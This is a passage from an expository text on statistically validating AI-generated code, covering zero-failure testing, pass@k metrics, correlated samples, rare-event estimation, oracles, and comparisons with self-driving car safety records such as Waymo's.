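He first computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the old version's failure probability and takes its lower end, pL. He then runs the patched version ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − pL) times. If it never fails, he can conclude with confidence C that its failure probability is below pL, the lowest plausible value for the old version.

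Suppose a version of `merge` with the nesting bug failed on 10 of 1,000 lists from a calendar. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 0.48%, so the patched version needs about 620 clean runs. Using the observed rate of 1% would reduce that to 299, but the true rate might be lower than 1%. In a larger example, 800,000 of 200 billion runs exposed a bug. At 99.9% confidence, the formula requires about 1.7 million clean runs (the paper prints 1.8 thousand, which is too low by a factor of about a thousand). Netflix, which by Böhme's figures handled a million requests a second in 2018, could collect these in about two seconds.

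In simulations, this method needed fewer clean runs at high confidence than two standard tests, Fisher's exact and Mann–Whitney U. But it can only show that the failure rate fell. The original bug might still occur on rarer inputs, or the patch might have introduced a new one that hasn't appeared yet. An engineer who has recorded the failing inputs should also run the patched program on those.

### Measuring a generator

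To measure generator error, a tester needs a sample of programs. If 299 fresh requests for the same task produce 299 correct programs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that generator error on that task is below 1%.

The hard part is deciding whether each program is correct on every input. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 6% of the generator's versions of `merge` had the nesting bug and 4% had the all-day bug. Running 1,000 random tests on each program would expose nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. The tester would estimate generator error at about 6%, when it was 10%.

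Besides pass@1, many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task. If n attempts at a task include c correct ones, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

Pass@k is one minus the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct program. For example, suppose three of ten programs are correct. Of the 252 ways to pick five programs, 21 include no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, while pass@1 is 30%. A team can benefit from the higher figure only if it has an oracle to pick out a correct program from the five.

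The chance that all k attempts succeed, often written pass^k, is the relevant measure for someone who expects the generator to succeed every time. Its estimate is (c choose k)/(n choose k), which is 3/45, or 7%, for two attempts in this example.

The choice of measure can determine whether a generator seems to have improved. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared an open Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. On banking support tasks, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. Across all the tasks, however, the difference in pass@5 was no longer statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost identical. The training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. That consistency would matter to a team that uses the first program it gets, but hardly at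 all to one that requests 20 and can recognise a good one.

The formula for pass@k also gives meaningless results if the attempts aren't separate programs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises implementations that count each unit test run on a single program as an attempt. A program that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1.000, although both programs are wrong. In a small pilot on real software issues, the coding agent Claude Code passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests across five tasks but solved only one of them.

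A measurement also applies only to the setup that produced it, including the model, the prompt and the tools. Jiang and colleagues ran the same Anthropic model with two different names in its instructions and got pass@5 scores of 0.988 and 0.793. Some of the gap may be chance, because they used only ten tasks with eight attempts at each, but a published score still may not hold with a team's own prompts.

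### Why more inputs do not replace more programs

A tester who draws ten programs and runs each on 1,000 inputs has only ten independent draws from the generator, not 10,000 independent tests of it. If a program has a bug that many inputs trigger, it will fail repeatedly, so its later failures reveal little about other programs.

Milletarì and Kundu work out the effect for repeated attempts at a set of tasks, and the same algebra applies to repeated tests of a set of programs. With M programs and N inputs for each, the variance of the overall failure rate is

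v/M + q/(MN),

where v measures how much the failure probability varies between programs and q is the average variance of a single test result within a program. More inputs reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. If ρ = v/(v + q) is the correlation between two results from the same program, the whole sample is worth

MN / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ten programs, 1,000 inputs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10,000/500.5, or about 20. Even an unlimited number of inputs wouldn't raise it above 20. Testing 1,000 programs on ten inputs each takes the same 10,000 runs but is worth about 1,800 observations.

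For the invented `merge` generator, the correlation is about 0.32, so ten programs with 1,000 inputs each give about as much information as 31 independent observations. There is a 54% chance that none of the ten has the nesting bug, in which case all 10,000 runs will almost certainly pass. A tester who applied the rule of three to those runs would claim that the generator's average failure probability was below 0.03%. The true value is 2%, so this supposedly 95% limit would be wrong more than half the time.

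Benchmarks have the same structure, with tasks in place of programs and repeated attempts in place of inputs. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating all 400 attempts as independent made the standard error 2.9 times too small. Tasks can also be related to each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the similarity of questions about the same passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Coding tasks from one repository may resemble each other too, and all five tasks in the pilot with Claude Code came from the same astronomy library. A benchmark's designer therefore needs to ask how many sources the tasks come from as well as how many tasks there are, a point made in the title of a 2026 paper on planning evaluations, *How Many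 Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*.

The number of attempts per task should depend on the claim. A team that cares only about a fixed set of tasks can make its estimate as precise as it likes by repeating them. If it wants to estimate how the generator will do on new tasks, repeating the same ones soon helps little. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, making two attempts per task instead of one reduces the variance of the estimate by a third. Six attempts reduce it by five ninths, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour the evaluation is meant to measure.

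Repetition is more useful for comparing two generators on the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for both, so subtracting one generator's result from the other's on each task cancels much of the variation in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after this subtraction, randomness in individual answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two overall scores must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the results problem by problem and averaging several attempts reduces this to between two and four points.

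Small benchmarks need extra care because the usual error bars rely on a large-sample approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these error bars are usually much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a generator succeeds in all five of its attempts, the usual standard error is zero, although the zero-failure rule supports only a success rate above 55% at 95% confidence. Both this paper and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) favour Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible success rates and update it with the results. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, five successes leave a 95% probability that the true rate is above 61%.

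### Why very low failure rates resist testing

Standards for safety-critical systems often require failure rates far below anything in the table. For civil airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this target as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

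In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate such a rate. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would fall to 114 years. Reliably distinguishing this system from one ten times worse requires about three failures, which would take 342 years.

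These figures differ from the 35 days in the table because they are based on failures per hour, while the table gives failures per input. Control software may process ten inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input, and demonstrating it at 1,000 tests a second would take about 3,400 years. A function like `merge` is easier to test because its result depends only on the current input and each run takes microseconds. At ten trillion tests a day, the rate Böhme reported for Google's fuzzing service, 3 billion tests would take less than half a minute. But to support a limit of one failure in a billion inputs, the tester would have to know that the tests didn't leave out cases making up even a few billionths of real use.

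Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still require decades of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. The trend suggested that developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Finding the last bug would take 42 years at 1,000 tests a minute. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so developers fix them first and are left with ones that are harder to find and matter less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

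Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But the versions may share mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't rule this out for a system that needs an extremely low failure rate, because joint failures would have to be as rare as the permitted system failures. For example, if each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate one joint failure in 10 billion hours,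 a rate a thousand times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how likely a system is to keep working after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate and describe the observer's prior opinion of it with two numbers, a and b. The chance of surviving another t hours is then

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer with almost no prior knowledge, a program that has run for time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. A failure-free run therefore gives only an even chance of another run of the same length. For separate tests, the formula is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), where n is the number of passes so far and m is the number of further runs. If a program passes a million tests and customers then use it a billion times, the chance that it never fails for them is about one in 1,000.

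This is consistent with the rule of three, which allows a failure probability of up to 3/n after n passes. Even a probability of 1/n would give a 63% chance of at least one failure in the next n runs. To expect much longer survival, an observer needs strong evidence from outside the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours must practically believe it before the test begins.

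A good record with earlier products is some evidence that the next one will succeed, but less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and we know nothing else about it, the estimated chance of success next time is 11/12. Even that estimate assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

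For short generated functions, complete ignorance is too pessimistic a starting point because it gives no weight to the possibility that the program is exactly correct, and generators often write exactly correct functions. In the `merge` example, 90% of programs are correct before any testing. A thousand clean random tests raise the probability that a program is correct to about 95.8%, because they practically rule out the nesting bug. Another thousand tests would then almost certainly pass too, but they would hardly change the 95.8% because they would almost never expose the all-day bug. The calculation depends on knowing how common each bug is among the generator's programs, which a team could learn only by thoroughly checking many programs for similar tasks.

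### Getting by with fewer samples

If a tester knows where failures are likely, *importance sampling* can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The tester draws more inputs from the suspicious region, then corrects for the oversampling by weighting each failure by the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

To estimate the failure probability of the all-day version of `merge` on uniformly random lists of two intervals to within 20%, a tester would need about 50 million lists with ordinary sampling. Instead, the tester can generate 1,000 lists, again making one interval in twenty an all-day booking. About 95 of the lists will contain exactly one all-day booking, and the program will fail on all of them. Such lists are about 49,000 times as common in this test as among uniform lists, so each counts as about 0.00002 of a failure. Adding up these weights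 and dividing by 1,000 gives about 1 in 519,000, usually to within 20%. The program also fails on lists with two all-day bookings, but they have a negligible effect on the total.

The tester must know the probability of each test input under both distributions, and every input that could cause a failure must have some chance of being drawn. If the program also fails on another kind of list that the tester rarely or never draws, the estimate may look precise but be far too low. The tester can reduce this risk by drawing part of the sample from the original distribution.

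Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives a rare kind of harmful answer. They altered the model's internal signals to make such answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, too few to confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. A team could try the same method to measure how often a code generator produces a rare bug, but it would need access to the model's token probabilities.

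*Splitting* is a form of rare-event simulation that breaks an unlikely failure into more likely steps. For the program that checks a file's first four bytes one at a time and crashes if all four match particular values, the tester first estimates the chance that a random first byte matches. The tester then keeps the matching byte fixed and repeats the process for each remaining byte. Each chance is 1/256, and multiplying all four gives 1 in 4.3 billion. Estimating this probability to within 20% takes about 400,000 runs in total, compared with about 400 billion by ordinary sampling. Like adaptive fuzzing, splitting works only if the tester can observe partial progress towards the failure.

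When testers don't know where the failures are, they can try to extrapolate from the worst results in a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that a model would give an unwanted response to each of several hundred queries. They then used the ten highest values to predict p for the worst query in a much larger set. Their method assumes that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000, −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 5% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

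When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and always drew both sets of queries from the same distribution. The experiments involved harmful information and multiple-choice questions about the model's own conduct. The closest equivalent for code would be to measure how often a generator fails each of several hundred tasks, then predict its error rate on the hardest of 100,000 similar tasks.

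A fixed program gives the tester less to extrapolate from, because each result is usually either right or wrong. A continuous measurement, such as the size of a rounding error or the time a run takes, can sometimes show that failures are getting closer. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often behaves discontinuously, so good results on nearby inputs may be little evidence that an input will work. For example, the all-day version of `merge` handles a 1,439-minute booking correctly but discards a 1,440-minute one.

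## Whether generated code can be validated as self-driving cars are

Self-driving cars are a familiar case of people judging software by its record in use. One argument holds that this works for cars but can't work for AI-written code:

1. A car has only a few controls, and its test miles are a sample of the roads it will meet.
2. A long enough record of safe miles can therefore validate the car.
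3. A code generator can output any text, so the space of its possible outputs has no bound.
4. No number of tests can cover an unbounded space, so tests can't validate the code.

A car has few controls but many possible behaviours. Suppose a car can only steer left, right or straight ahead while braking, coasting or accelerating, and its command can change ten times a second. An hour of driving then has 9³⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of commands, or about 10³⁴³⁵³. That is far more than the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens that a model could write, and nobody tests all of the car's sequences either.

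The argument also compares a driving system to a code generator, which is a different kind of thing. Between updates, a driving system is one fixed program, so it corresponds to one generated program, such as a single version of `merge`. A code generator corresponds to the company that keeps producing new driving software. A safe driving record is evidence about the version that drove those miles, but it doesn't directly show how good the next version will be.

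Gavran's *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* compares validating code to licensing human drivers. Most countries license a driver after a written exam and about an hour on the road, and current AI systems would easily pass both. These short tests are enough for people because examiners know how human drivers generalise and where they go wrong. Gavran argues that a handful of tests can be enough for human-written code for the same reason, but that AI agents may make stranger mistakes and so need many more tests or a formal model. This is a good objection to small sets of hand-picked tests, but a weaker one to random samples from actual use, because the zero-failure rule holds however strange the mistakes are.

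### How far a car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles it would take to demonstrate a self-driving car's safety. The benchmark was American human drivers in 2013, whose rates per 100 million miles were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes.

| Claim (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
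|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the zero-failure rule to miles instead of test inputs. For the second, the cars would have to drive until they had been in crashes with about 96 deaths. The third row uses the formula

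n = λ₁ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence level, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Without the second number, the chance is only 50% and the requirement falls to 5 billion miles. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, small improvements are very expensive to show. A car that reduced deaths by 5% would have to drive 215 billion miles, about 19 times as many as one that reduced them by 20%.

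Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, 400 years to drive 8.8 billion and about 500 to drive 11 billion. They concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars. They called their figures optimistic because they treated the fatality rate for human drivers as known and fixed, though it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

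Large improvements are much easier to show. If a car reduced deaths by 80%, a test that allowed up to two deaths in about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that the car's death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

The study came up again in December 2025 on a mailing list for system safety engineers. Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepted the arithmetic but called the 400-year figure silly because it assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who wrote the 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability with Bev Littlewood, replied that RAND's question was whether to allow mass use in the first place (quoted in Chambers, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Jones's 100,000 cars would already be in mass use. Aviation regulators have a similar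 problem, because accident statistics show that most airliner types turned out to be safe, but not whether a new type will be an exception.

Jones was right that the number of years depends on the size of the fleet, and Strigini was right that testing with a large fleet puts the public at risk. The objection matters much less for a function like `merge`, because one computer running 1,000 tests a second can finish 275 million in a little over three days, before anyone relies on the code.

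### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has logged far more miles than RAND's hypothetical fleet could have by now. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March and were adding over 4 million a week. In September, it reported a total of 271 million miles through June.

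Waymo's safety data show that its cars have had 82% fewer crashes per mile with any reported injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large to be due to chance. The human benchmark for all injury crashes includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

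The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people typically report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), the figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 222 billion miles by human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives a human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, which would mean about 200 crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove.

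The size of the advantage depends on the city and the kind of crash. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that, in the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it counts only crashes with injuries and also covers later years. Both human averages include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating them doesn't show that a car drives better than a sober, attentive person.

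Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in RAND's table, but RAND's figure applies only if there were no deaths. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*. With two deaths in 271 million miles, the 95% upper limit is about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice RAND's human rate. Any further deaths in the same miles would raise that limit.

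One response is to count only deaths that the car caused. In the Tempe crash, another car hit the motorcycle after the first impact, and a former Waymo adviser wrote that Waymo was apparently not at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But RAND's benchmark counts every death, regardless of fault. An analyst who excludes deaths that Waymo's cars did not cause must apply the same rule to human drivers. If that halved the human death rate, the zero-failure requirement would double to 550 million miles.

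The deaths therefore rule out the zero-failure interpretation for fatalities. They don't invalidate the evidence on injuries, which compares rates and allows for failures. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatalities. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach the 580 million miles calculated above around the end of 2027.

### Whether old miles cover new roads

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

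The company's 271 million miles supported no claim about how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Similarly, a dental practice's calendar contains no all-day bookings.

Freeway driving did reveal the fault, but only after passengers were on board. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of freeway driving. By June 2026, it had told federal regulators of more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. The Route 101 incident caused no injury or collision, so a count of crashes would not have included it. The regulator judged the behaviour dangerous because workers and equipment were in the construction zones, as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports.

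Good performance can carry over to new places too. In Atlanta, Waymo drove 5.4 million miles and had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. It had no crashes with serious injuries there, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.2 over the same distance, so a system no better than people would also have had none about 30% of the time. The earlier mileage alone was not enough to judge how safe Waymo would be in Atlanta or on freeways.

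Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give roadworks as an example of how driving conditions change over time, and ask how testers can keep up. They treat ordinary mileage as random testing, because each situation turns up as often as it does in use. Car developers often prefer *scenario-based testing*, dividing driving into types of situation and testing each type deliberately. Zhao and colleagues show that this partitioning can be better or worse than mileage at finding faults.

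Suppose there are 100 types of situation and a budget of 10,000 tests, and the car fails in 1% of situations of one type. Scenario testing runs 100 tests of each type, so it has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up 0.1% of driving, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. If it makes up 10% of driving, random tests would almost certainly find it. Scenario testing is therefore most useful for situations that are rare on the road, such as freeway construction closures.

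### What an unbounded space changes

Contrary to the last step of the original argument, it is possible to learn about a space without covering it. Sampling works even when the possible outcomes have no limit. For example, if someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the number of tosses could be any positive whole number. The chance of needing more than three is still exactly 1/8, and repeating the experiment about 670 times is enough to estimate that chance to within 20% at 95% confidence.

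This works because each repetition has a yes-or-no outcome, with a fixed probability of "yes". Whether a newly generated program is incorrect is the same kind of outcome, so a sample of new programs can estimate the generator's error rate even though the number of possible program texts is unlimited.

However, sampling can fail to estimate an average when the space is unbounded. Suppose a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. The average payment is infinite, so no number of games gives a reliable estimate of it.

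The damage a program can do may have a similar long tail. For example, a bug that costs £1 billion once in ten million runs adds £100 to the average cost of each run, but a million random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. A program that rarely fails can therefore still do a lot of damage on average. The same is true of cars, which is one reason to count deaths separately from minor crashes. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what a program can do, for instance by giving it no access to payments.

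### Why a driving record is easier to interpret

Mileage gives cars a widely accepted measure of exposure. A program has several possible measures, such as calls, users or days of operation, and the choice affects how reliable the program sounds. If a function fails once in a million calls and gets one call a minute, it will fail about once every two years. At 1,000 calls a second, it will fail about every 17 minutes. Rates per mile can also mislead if they count different things. Waymo points out that American drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compared its own rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would look much worse than it was.

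People usually notice a car crash, and regulators require the operator to report it. A program's wrong result can go unnoticed, so many runs without complaints may be much weaker evidence than the same number of tests with a reliable oracle. The construction closures show that cars have this problem too when the failure isn't a crash.

Regulators can also compare a self-driving car's failure rate with that of human drivers. There is no similar public record of how often human-written functions fail per call. However, Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that human crash rates vary widely and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A team replacing an old program has a better baseline because it can run the old and new versions on the same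 inputs.

The largest difference is that many cars run the same driving system, so every car's miles add to the evidence about it. Generated programs usually differ from one another, each with its own bugs and often only one user, so a company has to test each one separately. For short functions, this may take only seconds.

Speed partly makes up for this. Testing a self-contained function also has an advantage over simulating driving, because the tester runs the same code that customers will use and only the inputs may be unrealistic. A driving simulator also has to imitate the road, the sensors and other people's reactions. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether failure rates in simulation and on the road agree closely enough. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%), so the simulator fails the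 check. After an improvement, the simulator produces 58 near misses (2.9%) and passes.

They then run 50,000 simulated situations, which gives a rate of 2.83% with a margin of about 0.15 percentage points. That margin applies only to the simulator, because the road estimate still comes from 500 situations and has a margin of about 1.6 points. Generated code has the same limitation when it depends on something the tester has to imitate, such as a bank's payment system.

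### What can be known before testing

RAND's calculation uses no evidence except the miles driven. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because nobody puts a car on the road without other reasons to think it is safe. In 2019, he, Zhao and three colleagues reworked the problem using *conservative Bayesian inference*. Before the test, an assessor states a limited opinion about the failure rate, and the method then uses the least favourable starting beliefs consistent with that opinion.

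For example, suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the car's fatality rate is at most ε, and has no opinion about how the rest of the probability is distributed. To show that the rate is no higher than a limit p, the least favourable assumption puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is within the limit is then at least

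θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a tenth of that. An assessor who starts 90% sure that the car's death rate is no higher than ε needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. One who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs 524 million. Prior evidence can reduce the mileage to well below RAND's figure, but a sceptic needs almost twice that figure. Strigini said in the 2025 exchange that confidence after a safe record depends heavily on the confidence held before it.

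A team can use the same formula to apply evidence about a generator to one of its programs. Suppose the team has thoroughly checked many programs from the generator for similar tasks and found 90% exactly correct. For a new program, it can set θ to 0.9 and ε to zero. To become 95% sure that the program's failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 750 passing tests. If only half of the earlier programs were correct, it needs about 2,900.

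This partly answers the objection that each generated program is a new object. A team can use past programs to judge how much to trust a new one before testing it, much as examiners can rely on a short driving test because of their experience with people. But the team has to know that the new task is similar to the old ones. If it measured the generator on short calendar functions, 90% may be far too high an estimate for a network server. The team also cannot be certain that the measurement applies to a later model from the same company.

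### Whether evidence survives a change

Driving systems also change. Koopman notes that every software update, which might come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could every change in the surroundings. Chambers goes further, arguing that changing one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. His example is an outage on 2 July 2019, when a single bad firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web.

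Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because smaller groups would give less precise estimates. It says recent miles make up most of the total. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from such totals.

How much this matters depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose every weekly update invalidated all earlier evidence, leaving only that week's roughly 4 million miles. At the rates in Waymo's data, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about three. A system no better than people would have three or fewer only about once in 5,000 weeks, so one week could still show an improvement. Ruling out the human rate of serious-injury crashes would take about three and a half weeks without one. For fatal crashes, it would take more than a year, so that evidence would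 have to be combined across releases.

Evidence about an old version can still count if there is good reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old version met a limit and 95% sure that the new one is no worse, the probability that the new version meets the limit is at least 90%. Zhao and colleagues point to existing statistical models for this kind of reasoning. However, the assessor needs separate evidence that the new version is no worse, and a developer's intention to improve the software isn't enough.

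Waymo's cars have kept making some mistakes after the company tried to fix them. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July, but its cars entered construction closures in November. The federal road safety agency is also examining a software fix that was meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix in November 2025. These incidents show that the fix didn't remove the problem, though they don't prove that the rate stayed the same, because the later period was long and included many more miles.

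With a self-contained program, developers can measure how often an update changes the results. They can keep 3 million random inputs from actual use and run both versions of `merge` on all of them. If every result matches, the chance that the two versions differ on a new input is below one in a million at 95% confidence. The new version's failure probability is then at most one in a million higher than the old version's. The comparison doesn't need an oracle, because it only checks whether the results are the same.

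A car company can't do this as easily with recorded drives. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the driver behind may react differently, and after that the recording no longer shows what the car would have encountered.

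## Deciding whether a sampled output is correct

Comparing two versions of a program shows whether an update changed any results, but not whether the results are right. The tester needs an oracle to judge that, and a poor oracle can make a million runs almost useless. Suppose a tester runs the version of `merge` with the nesting bug on a million random lists of two intervals and checks only for crashes. The program returns about 333,000 wrong results and never crashes. The zero-failure rule correctly gives an upper bound of three in a million for the crash rate, but the rate of wrong results is more than 100,000 times that bound.

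If a program fails with probability p and the oracle catches a share s of the failures, the tester sees failures at a rate of s × p. More runs make the estimate of s × p more precise but don't correct for the failures the oracle misses. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/(sn). An oracle that catches one failure in ten therefore needs ten times as many clean runs to reach the same limit as one that catches every failure. If the oracle catches no failures, clean runs put no limit on p.

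An oracle can also reject correct results. If a program fails at rate p, and the oracle rejects a fraction s of wrong results and a fraction a of correct ones, the observed failure rate is sp + a(1 − p). For a program that fails once in a million runs, an oracle that rejects one correct result in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

The share s depends on the bug, because an oracle may always catch one kind of mistake and never catch another. Testers can estimate s by trying the oracle on programs whose correctness they already know. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for generated tests, using a pool of correct fixes and a pool of incorrect fixes for each software issue. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the known bugs differ from the ones the generator will produce.

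### What can serve as an oracle

The simplest oracle is a list of inputs with expected answers. A person can work out a few dozen answers by hand, but not a million. A model can write far more, but if the same model also wrote the program, it may misread the task the same way both times.

In *differential testing*, the tester runs the program and a reference implementation on the same inputs and compares the results. The reference can be the old version, another library or a slow program that is easy to get right. For `merge`, the reference could use the row of 1,440 boxes from the slow oracle and read off the unbroken stretches. The tester then gets an answer for each random input with almost no effort.

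Differential testing misses any mistake that the program shares with the reference. It can also raise false alarms when a task has several right answers or when an input falls outside what the specification allows. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates finding a difference from judging the program wrong. Someone still has to check whether the requirement determines the right result.

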